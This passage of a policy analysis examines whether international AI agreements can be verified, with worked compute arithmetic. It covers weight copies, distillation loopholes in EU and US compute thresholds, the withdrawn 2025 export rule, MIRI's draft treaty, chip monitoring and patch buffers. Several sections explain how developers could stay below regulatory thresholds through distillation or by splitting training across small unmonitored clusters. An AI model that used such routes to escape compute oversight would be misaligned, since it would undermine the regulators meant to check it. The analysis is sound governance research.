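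A state can declare a model, and even let inspectors test it, without making it any less useful. But it is hard to decide what to count, because one file can run on a thousand servers, and somebody can copy a 750-gigabyte model in ten minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Inspectors can watch an operator delete a file, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. Even if a state deletes every copy it has, copies held by others still work.

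Student models are even harder to account for. A student has its own weights and often a different size and design from its teacher, so inspectors can't match the two by comparing files. The developer may not fully know which models its own model learned from either, because web pages in its training data may contain another model's answers, as DeepSeek said of V3.

The table compares warships, exploits and models with AI chips, the specialized processors that developers use to train and run models.

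| | Can the parties count it? | Do they know who has it? | Does a reduction last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploit | Only by examining it, which lets others patch the flaw | No | Yes, on patched machines |
| Model weights | They can count models, but not copies | Only until a release, leak or theft | Not if anyone else has a copy |
| AI chips | Yes, in large clusters | Mostly | Yes, if inspectors witness the destruction |

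### Two states and a company outside the agreement

Suppose that everybody tells the truth, and that states A and B each have four models that can build working exploits. They agree to delete two each and to ban new training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A company in a third state, C, is not bound by the agreement. It matches the models in A and B 4 to 7 months after they first appeared (AISI's July 2026 estimate of the lag) and publishes the weights.

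When the agreement takes effect, A and B lose whatever the deleted models did better than the others, and they stop training larger ones. Their ability to build exploits hardly changes, because they can run the two remaining models on the servers that used to run four. Their declarations list the models but leave out how many copies are running and which exploits the deleted models had already written.

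Once the company in C publishes its weights, the agreement still restrains training in A and B, but it no longer limits who can build exploits. State A can truthfully declare two models while thousands of people in A download a third. If the company keeps improving its models, it will also overtake A and B. The freeze in A and B may slow the company down, since it will have no new models of theirs to learn from, but nobody knows by how much. A and B then have to bring C into the agreement, raise their own limit or accept that the company will stay ahead of them.

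The lag starts when the capability first appears, not when the agreement takes effect. If A and B began on the first day and took 120 days to complete their declarations, they would have at most about three months left before the release. Treaty negotiations usually take much longer than that.

Now suppose that a company in A builds a student model by training an open-weight base model on 800,000 answers from C's model, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1's students. The base model has 30 billion weights, and someone else trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Assume that each answer has 10,000 tokens, and that C's model has 1 trillion weights, uses all of them for every token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes six operations per weight per token, and running a model takes two. The student's total depends on which of these operations the agreement counts.

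| What the agreement counts | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the answers | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Training the base model | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the answers | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The student exceeds the 10²⁵ cap only if the agreement also counts the teacher's training. But that rule would make every student of C's model illegal, including a tiny one that translates menus.

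The cap still stops the company in A from training its own teacher like C's. In a truthful declaration, the company would report the student's size and the 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but it would not mention the teacher unless the form required it. DeepSeek's published comparison of R1 and its students did not cover exploits, so how well such a student would build them is uncertain.

### Thresholds in American and European law

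Existing rules use training compute mainly to decide which models need scrutiny, not to forbid them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that around 20 models appeared to exceed the European threshold at the end of 2024, and that no known model exceeded the American one.

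They warned that developers could use distillation to stay below both thresholds. Neither text made clear whether a student's total should include its teacher's compute when the teacher itself was below the threshold. They proposed that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten and adjust the student's total upward. The student in the example would then count as 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the European threshold. A student with 8 billion weights, trained in the same way, would count as about 9 × 10²⁴ and remain below it. The adjustment also depends on the developer admitting that it used distillation.

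A recital to the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) toward the threshold. But writing the answers in the example took only 1.6 × 10²² operations, about half a percent of the student's total. Nearly all the effort that made those answers valuable went into training the teacher.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest another test for modified models. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, training on the answers used about 0.04% of the base model's compute, or about 0.5% including the compute used to write the answers. Under a rule based on compute, this counts as a minor change, even if the student model has gained a dangerous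 skill.

The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. This is a useful safeguard against a capable student model, and regulators don't have to know which model was the teacher. But they would normally have to notice the capability first, and if the developer has already published the weights, the decision can't undo the release.

Pistillo and Villalobos note that an early version of California's Senate Bill 1047 took a different approach, covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have included an equally capable student model, however little compute its training took. The legislature dropped this wording from the final bill, which the governor vetoed.

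### The export rule of January 2025

The US Commerce Department tried to control model weights through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. The framework required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It did not apply to published weights or to any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

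That last exemption took account of spread, because refusing a foreign company a licence for a model achieves little if the company can download a better one. But the exemption also let developers outside the United States loosen the control by publishing better models. In the example, C's release would have exempted A's weaker models. The framework also did not restrict a model's answers, so it would not have stopped anyone from distilling an American model through an ordinary account.

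The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department complained that the rules were burdensome and hurt relations with countries the framework had placed in a lower tier. Those complaints were mostly about the framework's much larger system of chip controls, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the licences for weights would have worked.

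### Most Claude models fell below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. If the 2025 export rule had survived, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its new models abroad without a licence.

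Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, an AI safety law, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That belief flatters the company, but a developer has little reason to invent a claim that would bring more of its own models under regulation.

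In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals to enforce an agreement by monitoring chips, because small, unmonitored groups of chips might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Some arithmetic suggests that the worry about chip monitoring is only slightly premature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. At that rate, they would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁶. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find a data center of that size. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take the same time on 1,000 chips, which MIRI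 is unsure agencies could find. If leading developers learn to do with 10²⁵ operations what they now do with 10²⁶, chip monitoring will become much harder.

Proposed international limits on AI training differ widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four give no threshold because they focus on verification, and the other four would forbid training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, which would allow every Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, although developers would have to get a licence or accept monitoring above 10²⁵.

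### Why not limit capabilities directly?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute, an indirect measure of what a model can do, even though MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities. (FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute.) Nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until after training, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. Developers can estimate compute before they start, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

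Capability test results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual limits on computing during a test changes the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve. A limit on "models that can build a working exploit" would therefore need to specify a computing budget, which an attacker with more money could exceed. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the normal computing can make up for about 100 times less training.

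In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure between the two, pretraining loss, which is a model's average error when it predicts text after the long first stage of training. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

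Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw several drawbacks. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could miss large differences in capability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and so the same pretraining loss, but scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

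### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ operations.

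The draft treats the three channels of spread very differently.

It is strictest about published methods. Members would have to stop research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could not fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Scher and colleagues consider such bans normally a bad idea, but think a compute limit would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes *C* operations today and the limit is *K*, it comes within the limit after

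*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln 3 years

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations would thus fall below a limit of 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. One big discovery could shorten that considerably. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years' progress.

The draft does not try to stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues say that would not be feasible, but that inspectors could prevent large modifications. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open-weight.

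The draft has no clause on distillation. The closest provision restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Distillation is an old technique with many ordinary uses, so the treaty's technical body would have to decide whether that wording covers it. That body might never see the case, because the student in the example needs only 1.4 × 10²¹ operations of further training, far below the 10²² at which monitoring starts. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could do that in about a day. Generating the teacher's answers would take the same chips around 12 days if they worked as efficiently.

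This gap matters less for the treaty's main purpose than it seems to, because a student model learns mostly what its teacher can already do, and the treaty would stop anybody from training a much better teacher. Distillation would spread the capabilities of 2025 to smaller models, but would not by itself produce a superintelligence. The draft is therefore a serious response to capabilities that don't yet exist, but it deals poorly with skills people can already download, such as exploit building.

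Scher and colleagues recognize that waiting makes their task harder. Their plan focuses on training because they did not think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to need strict control when people ran them. If running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to monitor its use, which Scher and colleagues describe as more invasive. Most such monitoring would not cover people who download weights to a private machine.

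Scher and colleagues propose a much harsher answer to a company like the one in C than anything in existing AI law. The coalition would refuse chips to countries that did not join, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort could sabotage or bomb data centers. If this worked, it would prevent the next release, but it would require great powers to risk a war over a training run. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist, though they think governments might accept measures that build toward it.

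### Deciding before the weights are public

Supporters of agreements can fairly object that the failures described so far mostly involve models that have already spread, and that governments can still set binding rules for unreleased ones. Governments could require developers to test a model before release, give defenders advance notice, or remove a dangerous skill. Z.ai and Moonshot have each voluntarily tried a version of this.

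*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold and of their developers' information security and management. The security audit is important because a stolen model spreads as easily as a published one. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

Such rules require every developer with a comparable model to take part, since a single release makes the others' restraint much less useful. China might have its own reasons to cooperate. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China already wants to keep some model weights in the country, it gives up less by promising to do so.

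Declarations could be more useful for unreleased models than for an inventory of existing ones. Unlike declaring an exploit, telling another state about an unreleased model doesn't make it useless, and the warning gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its own figures. However, news of a capability may encourage rivals to pursue it, as Cottier thought had happened with GPT-3.

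Even if a developer doesn't release a model's weights, customers who buy access can use its outputs to train other models. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the model entirely to itself or control its customers.

### Access to teacher models

Access controls are meant to limit distillation by restricting who can query a model. Sokhansanj, who favors this approach, wants developers and the government to share information about fraudulent accounts, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. He also wants CAISI to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models already offer the same help. Without that research, governments can't tell how much safety stricter controls would add.

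Developers don't see all the questions people ask their models, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer other companies' models through their cloud services. CNAS quotes Amazon's assurance that customers' "inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers." A copier who spreads requests over several of these services leaves each company with only part of the evidence. An agreement would have to cover the cloud companies and resellers as well as the developers, and honest customers would lose some privacy.

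It would also have to work across borders. The Chinese officials who discussed distillation in Chengdu made no concrete commitment. If a state did agree to stop distillation, compliance would be hard to check, because a student model doesn't show which model it was distilled from. Even if access controls worked, they would restrict a new skill only until an open-weight model had it.

### Spread still takes compute and skill

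Many people doubt that capabilities spread as freely as files. Anyone who downloads a model with a trillion weights still needs expensive chips to run it, and a developer needs far more of them to build the next one. The tacit knowledge of experienced teams also spreads more slowly than published code. These are reasons to control compute, and chips come closer than models to meeting the conditions of an ordinary arms treaty.

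Under the treaty Scher and colleagues describe, members would register the location, type, number and, where available, serial number of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s. They would do this within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Destroying chips would reduce a member's stock, and the member could not restore it by downloading a file.

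Anthropic's spending shows that compute remains important despite the low cost of single training runs. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts this spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1 million, so a run of 10²⁶ would cost roughly $100 million at the same price per operation, or 1% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but it also pays for the experiments that make training more efficient, which a limit on the largest run does not restrict.

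Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every computing job and the chip-hours it used, and publish the share that went into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% normally and 20% under an agreement to slow down. They acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. The published share would measure a developer's effort much better than a count of its models, but would not measure how much that effort achieved or what a competitor learned from the result.

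A compute limit also works only while dangerous models require a lot of compute to train. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for such a threshold: training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Developers could undermine the first by dividing a training run among many small sites. Governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but smaller clusters are harder to track, and tracking them is more intrusive. Distillation and better methods threaten the second condition, and moving chips into monitored buildings does not address that threat.

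The need for compute and skill therefore limits who can create a new capability more than who can use an old one. A student like the one in the example needs about two weeks on 16 chips, which MIRI priced at around $500,000 in 2025, though renting them would cost much less. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company, a state or a well-funded criminal group easily could.

### Using the lag to prepare

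If a capability is going to spread anyway, governments can use the time before it does. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. She argued that trying to stop a given level of AI from spreading is usually a losing strategy, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Once the first developer reaches it, society has a warning and can prepare before the capability becomes cheap and common.

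This suits software better than most other fields because exploits stop working once the flaws they use are patched, even though the ability to write exploits remains. If a model finds a flaw during the buffer, the maker can issue a patch, and attackers who later get an equally good model can't use that flaw on machines that have installed it. But the buffer lasts only 4 to 7 months. If defenders need a month to find a flaw, another to write the patch and four more to get it onto most machines, they take six months, and a release after four leaves many machines exposed. If every developer agreed to hold back its weights for three months after warning defenders, the buffer would grow to between 7 and 10 months. That may be easier to negotiate than a ban, since nobody would have to give up a model.

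Defenders also have to prepare for models well below the frontier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee relied on press reports, which don't establish how much the model contributed. Still, even a long buffer does little for organizations that haven't used it to prepare.

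Scher and colleagues doubt that preparation can be enough in general. They agree that defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then in which AI can attack them. For some other technologies, such as biological weapons, they think defense may be too difficult. A buffer helps only if defenders can use the time to prepare, so their objection is much stronger for biology than for software, where each patch permanently removes a vulnerability that an attacker could have used.
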